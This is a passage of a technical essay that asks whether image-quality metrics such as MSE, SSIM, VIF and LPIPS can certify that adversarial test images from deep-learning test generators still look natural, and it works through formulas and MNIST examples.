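# Can image-quality metrics certify that an adversarial test image is still natural?

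## What image test generators produce, and what counts as natural

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and developers judge them by their accuracy on images held back from training. An adversarial test image is one built deliberately to make the classifier choose the wrong label. Security researchers study such images as attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broad definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Software engineers write programs called test generators to produce such images in bulk, so that they can test a system before release. Many of their studies use an image-quality metric, a formula that scores how good an image looks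 or how closely it matches another, as evidence that the images are natural.

For example, a small network might correctly label a handwritten 5 from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and centred on a black background. A tester wants to know whether the network would misread other fives that people might write. MNIST does not contain all such fives, and gathering and labelling more is expensive, so a generator makes variants of the original 5 until the network gives one a different label.

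Nobody has labelled the variant, though, so testers have no known right answer against which to judge the network's answer. They call this the oracle problem. Most generators get around it by starting from a seed image whose label is known, changing it a little, and assuming that the label still applies. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced an early generator, instead gave each altered image to several networks trained on the same data and treated a disagreement between them as a likely error. It reported thousands of erroneous behaviours in fifteen networks without any manual labelling.

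### Three ways of making the image

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) sorts generators by what they alter. The oldest family changes pixels directly. DeepXplore can brighten or darken the whole picture, paste in a small patch of random pixels, or alter random squares, and it uses these edits to push the model towards a wrong label. A later tool, DLFuzz, adds noise to the seed image. The 5 comes out speckled or washed out, but its strokes stay in place.

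A second family searches the latent space of a generative model. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) observe in *SINVAD* that almost every possible 28-by-28 pixel grid looks like television static, and only a tiny fraction look like digits. A generative model trained on real digits learns to turn a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a digit-like picture, so a search that alters the vector should keep producing digit-like pictures. In their demonstration, a search over pixels and a search over latent vectors reached the same target score, but the pixel search produced structureless noise while the latent search produced something close to a digit.

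Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, give the procedure in full. The generator takes the latent vector of a 5, makes a population of copies with random noise added, decodes each copy into an image and runs the classifier on it. It then computes

fitness(x) = (confidence that x is a 5) − (highest confidence in any other digit).

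A negative fitness value means the network has misclassified the image, and the search stops. Otherwise the program keeps the vectors with the lowest fitness, splices pairs of them together, adds noise and tries again, doubling the size of the noise when a round makes no progress. It also clamps every number in the vectors to the range observed in training, to discourage unrealistic pictures. The fitness formula does not account for which digit the picture actually shows. Turning the 5 into a clear 6 therefore lowers the fitness, and the generator records an error even though the network labels the 6 correctly.

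Newer tools carry the same risk in different ways. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes a tool that moves the seed's vector a controlled distance towards the vector of an image from another class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise step by step. This tool synthesises its starting image from random noise instead of using a real seed, then adjusts the diffusion model until the classifier fails. Any measure of closeness to the original therefore compares the test image with another synthetic image.

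The third family edits an abstract description of an image and renders it again. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) represents the 5 as a chain of smooth curves, each defined by a start point, an end point and two control points. Its tool, DeepJanus, moves a point slightly and converts the curves back into a 28-by-28 image. The strokes stay smooth, so small edits still look like handwriting. For a driving simulator, DeepJanus moves points on a road's centre line and renders the new road. The method requires a good description of the subject, and Riccio and Tonella found none for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday classes.

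### How an unreadable image becomes a fault

Ordinary software can reject invalid input. A square-root function given a negative number raises an error, and a tester who sees it knows that the function worked correctly. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, point out that a typical network has no such output. An animal classifier given a photograph of a car returns an animal. The network's confidence does not reliably identify invalid input either. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise at all but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence.

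Riccio and Tonella adapted DeepXplore to look for misclassifications by a single network. In this version, the brightening step repeatedly raises every pixel value in the image of the 5 until the image is almost entirely white and no reader could find a digit in it. The network still returns ten confidence values, and the highest might be for 8. The generator compares 8 with the seed's label, 5, and logs a misclassification. Riccio and Tonella found such near-white and near-black images among DeepXplore's output.

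The usual success rate, misclassified images divided by generated images, does not exclude invalid images. A generator that had produced black images could therefore score 100% in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, a comparison by Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025). Some tests do not use the seed's label and instead count a fault when the prediction changes from seed to variant, or when two networks disagree. Duan and colleagues use both rules but caution that a changed prediction is evidence of an unstable decision, not a definitive semantic error.

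Such false faults cost money because a developer has to look at each failure and decide whether it matters. Dola and colleagues ran an automatic check on the output of three generators and classed an average of 42% of the tests as invalid. They also found that invalid images can inflate neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a test set activates. Testers treat high coverage as a sign that a test set is thorough.

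In the DeepJanus study, Riccio and Tonella compared a well-trained digit classifier with a poor one and asked 20 crowdworkers to judge the images at which each began to fail. The poor classifier's failures were more often still readable digits, while the good one tended to fail on images that people also struggled to read. So the better the system, the larger the share of its recorded failures that are likely to be worthless as tests.

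### Four meanings of "natural"

Writers who call a test image natural may mean any of four things. *Imperceptible change* means that people do not notice the alteration to the seed. *Label preservation* means that people still assign the image to the seed's class. *Validity* is weaker and means that people recognise the image as belonging to the task and can give it one of the task's labels, not necessarily the seed's. *Realism* means that the image looks as if it came from the same source as the real images, which people can judge without seeing the seed.

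| What happened to the 5 | Imperceptible change | Label preservation | Validity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too faint to notice | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Background turned visibly grey | no | yes | yes | no |
| Strokes bent into a clean 6 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Brightened until almost white | no | no | no | no |

The two middle rows cause most of the confusion. A 5 on a grey background is easy to read, but MNIST contains no such image. The clean 6 looks like a real MNIST digit, but the classifier that labels it 6 is correct. Riccio and Tonella found that such changes of digit happen in practice. When they tested SINVAD on small photographs of house numbers, people judged 90% of its images valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the seed's digit.

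The meanings are not independent. If the seed is a clear, typical 5, an imperceptible change guarantees the other three, which is why testers like small changes. The guarantee depends on the seed, because an imperceptible change to an illegible scrawl gives another illegible scrawl. Label preservation implies validity, since the seed's label is one of the task's labels. Realism implies neither, because a blurred crop of a house number can look just like its source and still be unreadable.

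The literature does not use these words consistently. Riccio and Tonella hold that a digitally altered dog can be valid while looking extremely unrealistic. Weissl and colleagues ask their human raters separate questions about the label and about realism, but they also suggest that a recognisable, cartoon-like image is arguably not a valid test. The word "imperceptible" is even more likely to mislead. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses it for what the terms above call realism. Raters score how modified each image looks, and the alterations count as imperceptible if the average score for altered images differs from the average for unaltered ones by no more than a set tolerance, which is 0.2 in the paper's own analysis. The standard is the source collection as it is, including any low resolution or odd lighting.

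Which meaning of "natural" matters depends on the purpose. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker whose altered image must be indistinguishable from the starting image, one who need only preserve its content, and one who may submit anything that looks like a real input. Their example of the second is a pirate stream of a boxing match, where viewers tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can watch the fight. Someone testing a digit reader needs a readable digit with a known label, of a kind the system might plausibly receive. The system's users never see the starting image, so making the change imperceptible is useful only because it ensures that the original label still applies.

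### What a certificate needs

Metrics come in three kinds. A full-reference metric compares an image with its seed. A no-reference metric scores one image by itself. A set-level distance compares a batch of images with a batch of real ones, so it cannot show that any single image is natural. These metrics do not fit the four meanings of "natural" equally well, because a comparison with the seed most directly measures the size of the change, which testers care about only indirectly.

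Developers usually support a metric with a rank correlation. People rate a set of images, the metric scores the same set, and the correlation compares the two orderings: 1 for identical order, 0 for no relation, −1 for exact reversal. In Spearman's version, for n images without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between an image's two ranks. Suppose there are ten variants of the 5, and people can read the best five and none of the others. The metric orders them correctly except that it swaps neighbours: first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Every d is 1, and ρ is 0.94, an excellent result. A tester who keeps the metric's top five nevertheless keeps an unreadable image, one of the five that should have gone. The correlation also gives no hint of where to draw the line, since it would be the same if people could read nine of the ten, or only one.

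To certify an image is to accept it because of its score and take responsibility for that decision. This requires a threshold fixed in advance, a defined set of images for which the threshold holds (covering the seeds, the generator and the system under test), and a bound on how often the threshold accepts an image it should reject. Industrial measurement has long worked this way. A guide on conformity assessment from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2012) describes acceptance limits that balance the risk of accepting bad items against the risk of rejecting good ones. It treats assurance about one measured item separately from average assurance over many nominally identical items. Generated images vary widely, so an average holds only for the mix of images it was computed from.

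The bound can refer to either of two quantities, which can differ widely. One is the false acceptance rate, the share of invalid images that the check accepts. The other is the share of accepted images that are invalid. Riccio and Tonella's counts for SelfOracle give an extreme case. SelfOracle is a validator, an automatic check that accepts or rejects test images. It trains a network to compress and rebuild real digits, and rejects any image that the network rebuilds badly. On the MNIST variants where two human judges agreed, SelfOracle accepted 418 images, of which 19 (4.5%) were invalid. Those 19 were all the invalid images the judges had found, so the false acceptance rate was 100%. All 60 images that SelfOracle rejected were readable digits.

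This is not visible from plain accuracy. SelfOracle agreed with the judges on 83% of those images, but accepting every image would have given 96% agreement. Accuracy is still the main measure in recent work, including the comparison of seven validators by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues in *DEEPNAQQAL*.

The share of accepted images that are invalid depends not only on the share of invalid images the validator accepts, but also on how many the generator makes. Suppose a validator accepts 10% of invalid images and 90% of valid ones. If 5% of the generated images are invalid, fewer than 1% of the accepted ones are. With the same validator, the figure rises to about 7% if 42% of the generated images are invalid, the average that Dola and colleagues measured, and to half if 90% are. If good classifiers do fail mainly on digits that people cannot read, a validator that seemed reliable on a weak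 network's failures will accept a much larger proportion of invalid images among a strong network's failures.

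## Mean squared error, the universal image quality index and SSIM

Mean squared error (MSE), the universal image quality index (UQI) and the structural similarity index (SSIM) are full-reference metrics. Their formulas are short enough that one can work out by hand which images a threshold on the score would accept.

### Mean squared error and PSNR

For a seed x and an altered image y, each with N pixels,

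MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

In an 8-bit greyscale image, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If every pixel changes by 10 grey levels, the MSE is 100. Engineers often convert the result to decibels and call it the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE),

where L is the range of possible pixel values, here 255. An MSE of 100 gives a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, and halving the MSE adds about 3. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. For images with the same range, PSNR contains no information that MSE lacks.

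Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, criticise the metric but first explain why engineers like it. They had a stake, having invented UQI and helped to invent SSIM. MSE has no parameters to set and takes one multiplication and two additions per pixel. Its square root is proportional to ordinary geometric distance, so if B lies within 5 of A, and C within 5 of B, then C lies within 10 of A. The MSEs of independent errors also add up, so noise with an MSE of 40 followed by unrelated noise with an MSE of 60 gives 100 on average. The formula is smooth and convex, which makes it easy to minimise. Decades of published results use MSE, so anyone comparing a new method with old ones has to report it.

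None of this relates to whether people notice the change. Wang and Bovik list four assumptions behind using MSE to judge image fidelity, and they built a picture to refute each one.

1. *The arrangement of the pixels does not matter.* They added noise to a photograph, then shuffled the clean and noisy versions in the same way, sorting the pixels by brightness. The MSE stayed the same, but the noise was much more obvious in the sorted picture.
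2. *The relation between the image and the error does not matter.* They added one error pattern to two photographs. In the photograph whose own pattern the error followed, the damage looked mild. In the other it looked much worse.
3. *The sign of the error does not matter.* They added a constant to every pixel, which brightens the picture, and then added the same constant with a random sign at each pixel, which covers it in noise. Both versions have an MSE of 400.
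4. *All pixels matter equally.* They spread noise evenly over a portrait. It looked severe on the smooth skin and was almost invisible in textured areas.

The same objections apply to every Lp norm. An Lp norm raises the size of each pixel's change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so it ignores arrangement and sign. Researchers studying attacks commonly use restricted perturbations, which are changes whose Lp norm stays below a fixed limit.

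### Equal error, unequal damage

Wang and Bovik's best-known demonstration uses a portrait of Einstein. They altered it in six ways and adjusted the strength of each alteration until all six had almost the same MSE. They then added small geometric changes. The SSIM scores in the table come from the formula explained below, and a score of 1 means the images are identical.

| Change to the portrait | MSE | SSIM |
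|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised | 309 | 0.987 |
| Contrast stretched | 306 | 0.928 |
| Isolated pixels corrupted | 313 | 0.730 |
| Blurred | 308 | 0.641 |
| Heavily compressed (JPEG) | 309 | 0.580 |
| Random noise added | 309 | 0.576 |
| Rotated slightly | 577–590 | 0.549–0.551 |
| Shifted slightly sideways | 871–873 | 0.399–0.404 |

The brightened portrait looks fine and the compressed one looks terrible, yet MSE does not distinguish them. The shifted portrait has nearly three times the MSE of the compressed one but has lost almost nothing a viewer would miss.

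Test generators can run into the same problem. Suppose ten white pixels are enough to close the lower left of a handwritten 5 and make it a 6. In a 28-by-28 image, that stroke produces an MSE of 10 × 255² / 784, or about 829. If the black background fills four fifths of the original image, lightening it by 35 grey levels produces an MSE of 0.8 × 35², or 980, and the digit is still a readable 5. A tester who accepts images with an MSE below 900 would keep the 6, still labelled 5, and discard the 5 with the lighter background.

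A lower threshold would exclude both, and a low enough one would exclude every visible change. MSE can therefore support a claim about very small changes, provided someone has established how small they must be, but it is of little use for visible ones.

### UQI: correlation, brightness and contrast

Wang and Bovik's first alternative appeared in *A Universal Image Quality Index* (2002). They treated any distortion as a combination of three things: a loss of correlation with the original, a change in brightness and a change in contrast. For two matching patches x and y, let μx and μy be the average pixel values, σx and σy the standard deviations, which measure how widely the pixels vary around those averages, and σxy the covariance, which is positive when the two patches tend to be light and dark in the same places. Then

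UQI = [σxy / (σxσy)] × [2μxμy / (μx² + μy²)] × [2σxσy / (σx² + σy²)].

The first factor is the ordinary correlation coefficient, between −1 and 1. It is 1 when one patch is an exact brightened or stretched copy of the other. The second factor compares brightness and equals 1 only if the averages match. The third compares contrast in the same way. Since σxσy cancels, the product simplifies to

UQI = 4σxyμxμy / [(σx² + σy²)(μx² + μy²)].

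A program computes this inside a small window, moves the window by one pixel and repeats, then averages the results over the whole image. Working locally matters because a photograph can be bright and smooth in one corner and dark and busy in another.

A four-pixel patch shows the difference from MSE. The seed patch is (100, 100, 140, 140), with average 120 and variance 400. One altered version is brighter, (110, 110, 150, 150), and the other is noisy, (110, 90, 150, 130). In both versions, every pixel differs from the seed by 10 grey levels, so both have an MSE of 100.

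| Altered patch | MSE | Correlation | Brightness | Contrast | UQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened | 100 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Noisy | 100 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.889 |

Brightening the patch raises its average from 120 to 130 but leaves the variance at 400 and the pattern intact. The brightness factor is 2 × 120 × 130 / (120² + 130²) = 0.997. In the noisy patch, the average stays at 120 but the variance rises to 500. Its covariance with the seed is 400, so the correlation is 400 / √(400 × 500) = 0.894. UQI penalises the noise far more than the brightening, as most viewers would.

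The paper reports that its index, which uses no model of human vision, showed "surprising consistency" with people's judgements of quality across several kinds of distortion and performed significantly better than MSE. The evidence was modest. One illustration was a set of pictures with equal MSE, like the Einstein portraits. MSE cannot rank such a set, so any metric that puts the pictures in a sensible order will beat it. The paper that introduced SSIM two years later described the earlier findings as promising results on simple tests.

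### What happens on a black background

Suppose we raise one pixel of an entirely black seed patch by a single grey level, from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0). Nobody could see this change, but it makes UQI drop to 0. The seed patch's average is 0 because every pixel is black, and its covariance with any other patch is 0 because its pixels do not vary. The numerator of the simplified UQI formula is therefore 0, while the denominator is a small positive number.

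UQI would also be 0 if the pixel had turned fully white. When the seed patch is black, UQI gives the same score to an invisible speck and a clearly visible new stroke.

UQI is undefined when each patch is a uniform shade of grey, including black, because the formula gives 0 divided by 0. This happens even when the generator leaves a patch of black background untouched. Software has to supply a value by convention, and 1 is the natural choice for identical patches.

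These cases are rare in most photographs but common in MNIST, where much of each image is pure black. An 8-by-8 window fits into a 28-by-28 image in 21 × 21 = 441 positions. If the image is a handwritten 1 whose stroke stays within the middle six columns, a pixel in the fourth column, halfway down, lies inside 32 of those windows, and all 32 are black in the seed. Raising that pixel by one grey level lowers all 32 scores from 1 to 0 and the UQI of the whole image to 409/441, or 0.927. If a generator adds noise of one grey level across the background, every formerly black window that it touches scores 0. A tester who relied on UQI here would reject good tests because of changes too small to see.

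### SSIM and its constants

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM as a generalisation of UQI. Their argument was that human vision is good at extracting the structure of a scene, and that the structure of objects does not depend on how brightly they are lit. A metric should therefore separate changes in lighting from changes in structure. They kept the three factors and added a small constant to the top and bottom of each fraction:

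brightness: l = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

structure: s = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

With the usual choice C₃ = C₂/2, the product is

SSIM = (2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂) / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)].

The constants C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)² depend on the pixel range L. For 8-bit images, they are 6.5025 and 58.5225. Setting all the constants to zero reduces SSIM to UQI.

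The score is 1 only for identical images. *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on adapting the index to floating-point data, points out that a patch can score below 0 only if the covariance between the two images is negative there, meaning that pixels lighter than average in one image tend to be darker than average in the other.

The constants barely affect the scores of the earlier patches. The brightened patch still scores 0.997, and the noisy one moves from 0.889 to 0.896. The black patch scores 0.987 under SSIM, compared with 0 under UQI, because the brightness term becomes 6.5025 / (0.0625 + 6.5025) = 0.990 and the combined contrast and structure term becomes 58.5225 / (0.1875 + 58.5225) = 0.997. (Wang and colleagues divide by N − 1 instead of N when computing the variance, which gives 0.986.) Two black patches score exactly 1. In the image of the handwritten 1, each of the 32 affected windows stays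 above 0.999.

So for digits on a black background, the constants strongly affect the score. They are also easy to set wrongly. Neural networks often take pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and L must then be 1. If a tester leaves L at 255, the constants outweigh the pixel values, and a black patch compared with a white one scores 0.87 instead of 0.0001, so almost any test image would pass.

Correct implementations of SSIM can differ. *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) describes the original version, which uses an 11-by-11 window, gives the most weight to pixels near its centre, and discards positions where the window would extend past the image's edge. This window covers a small detail of a photograph 512 pixels wide, but it spans more than a third of the width of an MNIST digit and leaves only 18 × 18 positions. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares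 commonly used implementations and finds that they make different design choices. A threshold such as "SSIM above 0.95" therefore means little unless the tester also names the software and its settings.

### How different is SSIM from MSE?

Several researchers have argued that SSIM is closer to MSE than its reputation suggests. The algebra is simple. For any two patches,

MSE = σx² + σy² − 2σxy + (μx − μy)².

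If the averages are equal, the last term vanishes and the brightness factor is 1. Rearranging what remains gives

SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σx² + σy² + C₂).

Within one window, and with brightness unchanged, SSIM is 1 minus the ratio of MSE to a measure of how much the two patches vary. The noisy patch confirms this: 1 − 100 / (400 + 500 + 58.5) = 0.896.

Horé and Ziou (2010), in *Image Quality Metrics*, used this kind of relation to connect SSIM with PSNR for blur, random noise and two kinds of compression. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller summarize the result as a nearly linear relation between PSNR and the version of SSIM without constants, for SSIM values from 0.2 to 0.8 and images of about equal brightness. They take this as a reason to doubt that SSIM reflects perception at all, since nobody claims that MSE does.

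The division makes a real difference, so that conclusion goes too far. Adding the noise from the example, ten levels up or down, to a flat grey patch gives an SSIM of 0.37. Adding it to a high-contrast patch, (20, 20, 220, 220), gives 0.995, although the MSE is 100 in both cases. People find noise more visible on smooth skin than in busy texture, as Wang and Bovik's portrait showed, and SSIM captures some of that effect. But the algebra does show that SSIM depends only on averages, variances and covariances, so it does not represent strokes, loops or digits.

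Dosselmann and Yang (2009), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of the Structural Similarity Index*, tested the connection between MSE and SSIM on real pictures. They took 15 standard test photographs and made five sets of ten distorted versions of each, using noise, blur, compression, sharpening and coarser grey levels. They ranked the images in each set by MSE and by SSIM. The average rank correlation over the 75 sets was 0.91, with individual sets ranging from 0.64 to 1. Where the rankings disagreed, MSE tended to penalize noise more and SSIM tended to penalize blur more. In one set made from a picture of a mandrill, a strongly blurred version had a lower MSE than a noisy one (567 against 692) but a much lower SSIM (0.12 against 0.51).

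They also objected to the Einstein demonstration. It includes a brightness change and a contrast change, which SSIM is designed to penalize only lightly, and the strength of the other distortions happens to favor SSIM. They found that with a little more noise or a little less blur, SSIM would rank the pictures in the wrong order. They then produced versions of another photograph with noise, blur and compression, all scoring between 0.45 and 0.50 on SSIM, and argued that these differ in quality as plainly as any set of images with equal MSE. The two researchers judged the quality themselves and did not ask a panel of viewers.

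Their evidence from human ratings came from Sheikh, Sabir and Bovik (2006), where SSIM's correlation with people's scores was 0.94 and PSNR's was 0.87. Dosselmann and Yang thought the gap surprisingly small, but SSIM still did better. Their formula for converting one metric into the other needs the averages and variances of the patches as well as the score, so two images with the same MSE can have very different SSIM values.

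One of their simplifications does not carry over to digit images. They dropped the constants from their derivation, reasoning that these only keep the arithmetic stable and have nothing to do with judging quality. That is nearly true for photographs, but on a black background the score is 0 without the constants and 0.987 with them.

Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2011), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, asked which of MSE's convenient properties survive in SSIM. They wrote SSIM as the product of a brightness part and a combined contrast-structure part. For each part, the square root of one minus its value is a root-mean-square error scaled by the size of the signals, and it obeys the triangle inequality, as distances do. SSIM itself is not a distance, but a sum built from the two parts correlated closely with it, at 0.967 over the 1,700 distorted images in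 one public database and 0.997 in another.

This matters for generators that alter an image in many rounds. Suppose a tool compares each new version only with the one before, and a patch keeps its average brightness and scores 0.99 at every step. The square root of one minus 0.99 is 0.1, and these roots add up over the steps. After two steps, the patch is guaranteed to score at least 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 against the seed. The guarantee falls to 0.75 after five steps and to 0 after ten, so the tool has to compare every version with the seed.

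### Where SSIM goes wrong

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller looked for image pairs on which SSIM contradicts what a viewer sees. Like Dosselmann and Yang, they relied on their own observation, in their case on a calibrated monitor, but many of their examples are simple enough for anyone to check.

SSIM's most serious problem for digit images concerns dark areas. When two uniform patches differ by 2 grey levels, SSIM is almost exactly 1 if one patch is white but 0.62 if one is black, although the difference is just as hard to see. At 26 grey levels above black, the score has fallen to 0.01, so brightening the patch further, even to white, can barely lower it. This happens because the brightness factor measures relative change, and any change is large relative to zero. Only C₁ softens this effect, and only for very small changes. A black patch loses half its brightness score once its average reaches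 2.55 grey levels.

The score therefore depends on how a dataset stores its images. MNIST has white digits on black, and lightening the background by 26 grey levels gives each empty window a score of 0.01. If the same digits were stored as black on white, darkening the background by 26 levels would give each empty window a score of 0.994. The digits are about equally legible in both cases.

SSIM therefore also leaves the tester with the earlier choice between the 5 on a grey background and the 5 that became a 6. When the background is lightened by 35 levels, every window that was wholly black scores 0.005. If a quarter of the windows were wholly black, the readable 5 can score at most 0.751. If the new stroke measures two pixels by five, it touches at most 108 of the 441 windows. Even if all 108 scored 0, the image of the 6 would still average 0.755.

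SSIM also handles fine patterns badly. On a sharp enough screen, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels can look the same as a uniform mid-grey, but SSIM gives the pair 0.004. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller also added a faint checkerboard of ±6 grey levels to the Einstein portrait and compared it with a copy carrying the opposite checkerboard. They could see little or no difference, yet many areas had negative scores. In a flat region the formula gives −0.10. Negative values also break some variants of the index. Multi-scale SSIM, which repeats the comparison at several resolutions, raises SSIM's factors to fractional powers, and a negative number raised to a fractional power is generally not a real number.

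In all these cases SSIM is too strict, so a tester who uses it would reject usable images. That wastes tests but does not let bad images through. SSIM can also be too lenient, which matters more for a certificate. It works on greyscale images, so people usually convert colour pictures first, and many different colours become the same grey. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller produced pairs of plainly different colours that scored about 0.99. In photographs, they found visible changes to a red door and a window shutter that SSIM did not detect at all for this reason. SSIM also gave high scores to noisy areas next to strong edges, where the large variance in the window hides the error.

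Wang and Bovik acknowledge that SSIM also handles small movements poorly. The formula compares pixels at matching positions, so a slight sideways shift lowered the Einstein portrait's score to 0.40, below that of the badly compressed version. They recommend a variant called complex wavelet SSIM, which compares wave patterns instead of individual pixels and gave the shifted portrait 0.93. Ordinary SSIM is a poor fit for generators like DeepJanus, which bend and move strokes, because a digit that has moved by a pixel or two is as good a test as before.

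### The job these metrics were designed for

Wang and colleagues list the settings they had in mind: acquiring, processing, compressing, storing, transmitting and reproducing images. A video service might use the score to monitor picture quality, or an engineer might use it to tune a compression program. Their main validation compared SSIM with human ratings of 344 images, all compressed with JPEG or its successor JPEG2000.

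In that setting, three conditions hold that a test generator does not guarantee. First, the original is a good picture. Wang and colleagues state that a similarity score measures quality only if one of the two images is assumed to be perfect. An illegible scrawl compared with itself scores 1. Second, the two images are aligned. Third, the damage comes from a process that does not depend on the content, so it blurs or roughens a digit but, unlike a test generator, does not favor changes that turn it into another digit.

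The raters were also asked to judge picture quality, not to name the image's class or say whether they could see any change. Wang and colleagues note that people give the same image different scores when they receive different instructions. SSIM was designed to give a contrast-stretched photograph a high score, even though the photograph visibly differs from the original, because the viewer has lost almost no information. A high SSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a change is imperceptible. It is somewhat better evidence that the local pattern of light and dark has survived, but how well that predicts human judgements of adversarial noise has to be tested by experiment.

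## Later measures: image statistics, learned features and whole-set distances

SSIM's formula doesn't account for what photographs usually look like. Some later measures use a statistical model of photographs, or features from trained neural networks. Others score an image without comparing it to the seed, or compare whole sets of images. How these measures work matters because some testers define their goal by the metric. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), for example, Huang, Zhao and colleagues define the perceptual quality of a test image as its score on common metrics such as MSE, PSNR and SSIM.

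### VIF: how much of the seed's detail survives

In *Image Information and Visual Quality* (2006), Sheikh and Bovik treat looking at a picture as receiving a message over a noisy line. Their metric, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the seed's information a viewer could still extract from the altered image, divided by how much they could extract from the seed itself.

The calculation begins with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into subbands, each containing detail of one size and direction. In photographs, most of the resulting numbers, called coefficients, are close to zero, and the few large ones cluster along edges and in textured areas. Sheikh and Bovik model each small block of coefficients as random values from a bell curve multiplied by a local strength, which is high in foliage and low in clear sky.

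They then describe any alteration as

altered coefficient = g × seed coefficient + noise.

The program slides a window over both images and uses linear regression to estimate g and the noise variance, σv². Blur lowers g, grain raises σv², and stretching the contrast pushes g above 1. The viewer's eyes and brain also add noise, with variance σn². This variance is the model's only adjustable constant, and Sheikh and Bovik set it by trying a range of values.

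For a coefficient whose variance in the seed is s², the information in bits is

seed: ½ log₂(1 + s²/σn²)

altered image: ½ log₂(1 + g²s²/(σv² + σn²)).

The published version works on blocks of nine coefficients, but each block breaks down into terms of this form. VIF adds up the terms for the altered image and divides by the sum for the seed. With s² = 15 and σn² = 1, the seed coefficient carries 2 bits:

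| Change | g | σv² | Bits left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Blur | 0.5 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Contrast stretched | 1.5 | 0 | 2.56 | 1.28 |

VIF is designed to allow scores above 1. Sheikh and Bovik altered one photograph in three ways with about the same MSE, and the VIF scores were 1.10 for the version with stretched contrast, 0.07 for the blurred one and 0.10 for the compressed one. They regard the stretched version as better than the original, though it is visibly different. So a high VIF does not show that a change is imperceptible. It is better evidence that the label is preserved, since a viewer who can recover most of the seed's detail can probably still recognise what the seed showed.

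VIF also handles the 5 on a grey background better than SSIM does. If the generator compresses the pixel range from 0–255 to 35–255, then g is 220/255, or about 0.86, there is no noise, and VIF is only slightly below 1.

VIF counts only information that was in the seed, so it can miss what the generator adds. Where the seed is perfectly smooth, s² is 0 and both formulas give 0 bits, whatever the generator has put there. Someone could paste an aeroplane into a clear sky and barely change the score. A stroke added to an MNIST digit does affect the score, because the regression window in the published version is 18 pixels wide and covers about 40% of the image. The new stroke therefore falls in the same window as old ones, and VIF counts it as noise.

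MNIST is outside the model's scope because Sheikh and Bovik define natural scenes as images of the visual environment taken with good cameras, and exclude text, drawings, cartoons and computer graphics. Like SSIM, the metric ignores colour.

VIF was tested on 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, with distortions that included noise, blur, transmission errors and two kinds of compression. Between 20 and 25 people rated each image by how visible and annoying the damage was. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.949 for VIF, 0.910 for SSIM and 0.820 for PSNR. But for poor images, the relation between score and rating varied with the type of distortion for every metric tested, though less for VIF than for PSNR. A low threshold would therefore correspond to different levels of quality in blurred and compressed images.

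### LPIPS: distance between network features

A network trained to classify photographs turns each image into a series of intermediate descriptions. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger shapes. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) found that distances between these descriptions match human judgements of similarity better than distances between pixel values do. They called their metric learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS).

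A layer's output is a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers, one per channel. A channel is a detector for one pattern. The program runs both images through the network and rescales the list at every position to length 1. It then subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a fitted weight, and adds up the squares. Finally it averages over the positions in each layer and sums over the layers:

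d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕw − ŷ₀ₗₕw)‖².

Here l is the layer, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of its grid, ŷ and ŷ₀ are the rescaled lists for the two images, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ is channel-by-channel multiplication. A distance of 0 means the weighted features are identical.

Suppose a position has two channels, where the seed gives (3, 4) and the altered image gives (4, 3). The rescaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, the squared differences add up to a distance of 0.08. If the second channel's weight is 0, the distance falls to 0.04. An altered image that gives (6, 8) has a distance of 0 from the seed, because rescaling removes the overall strength of the response.

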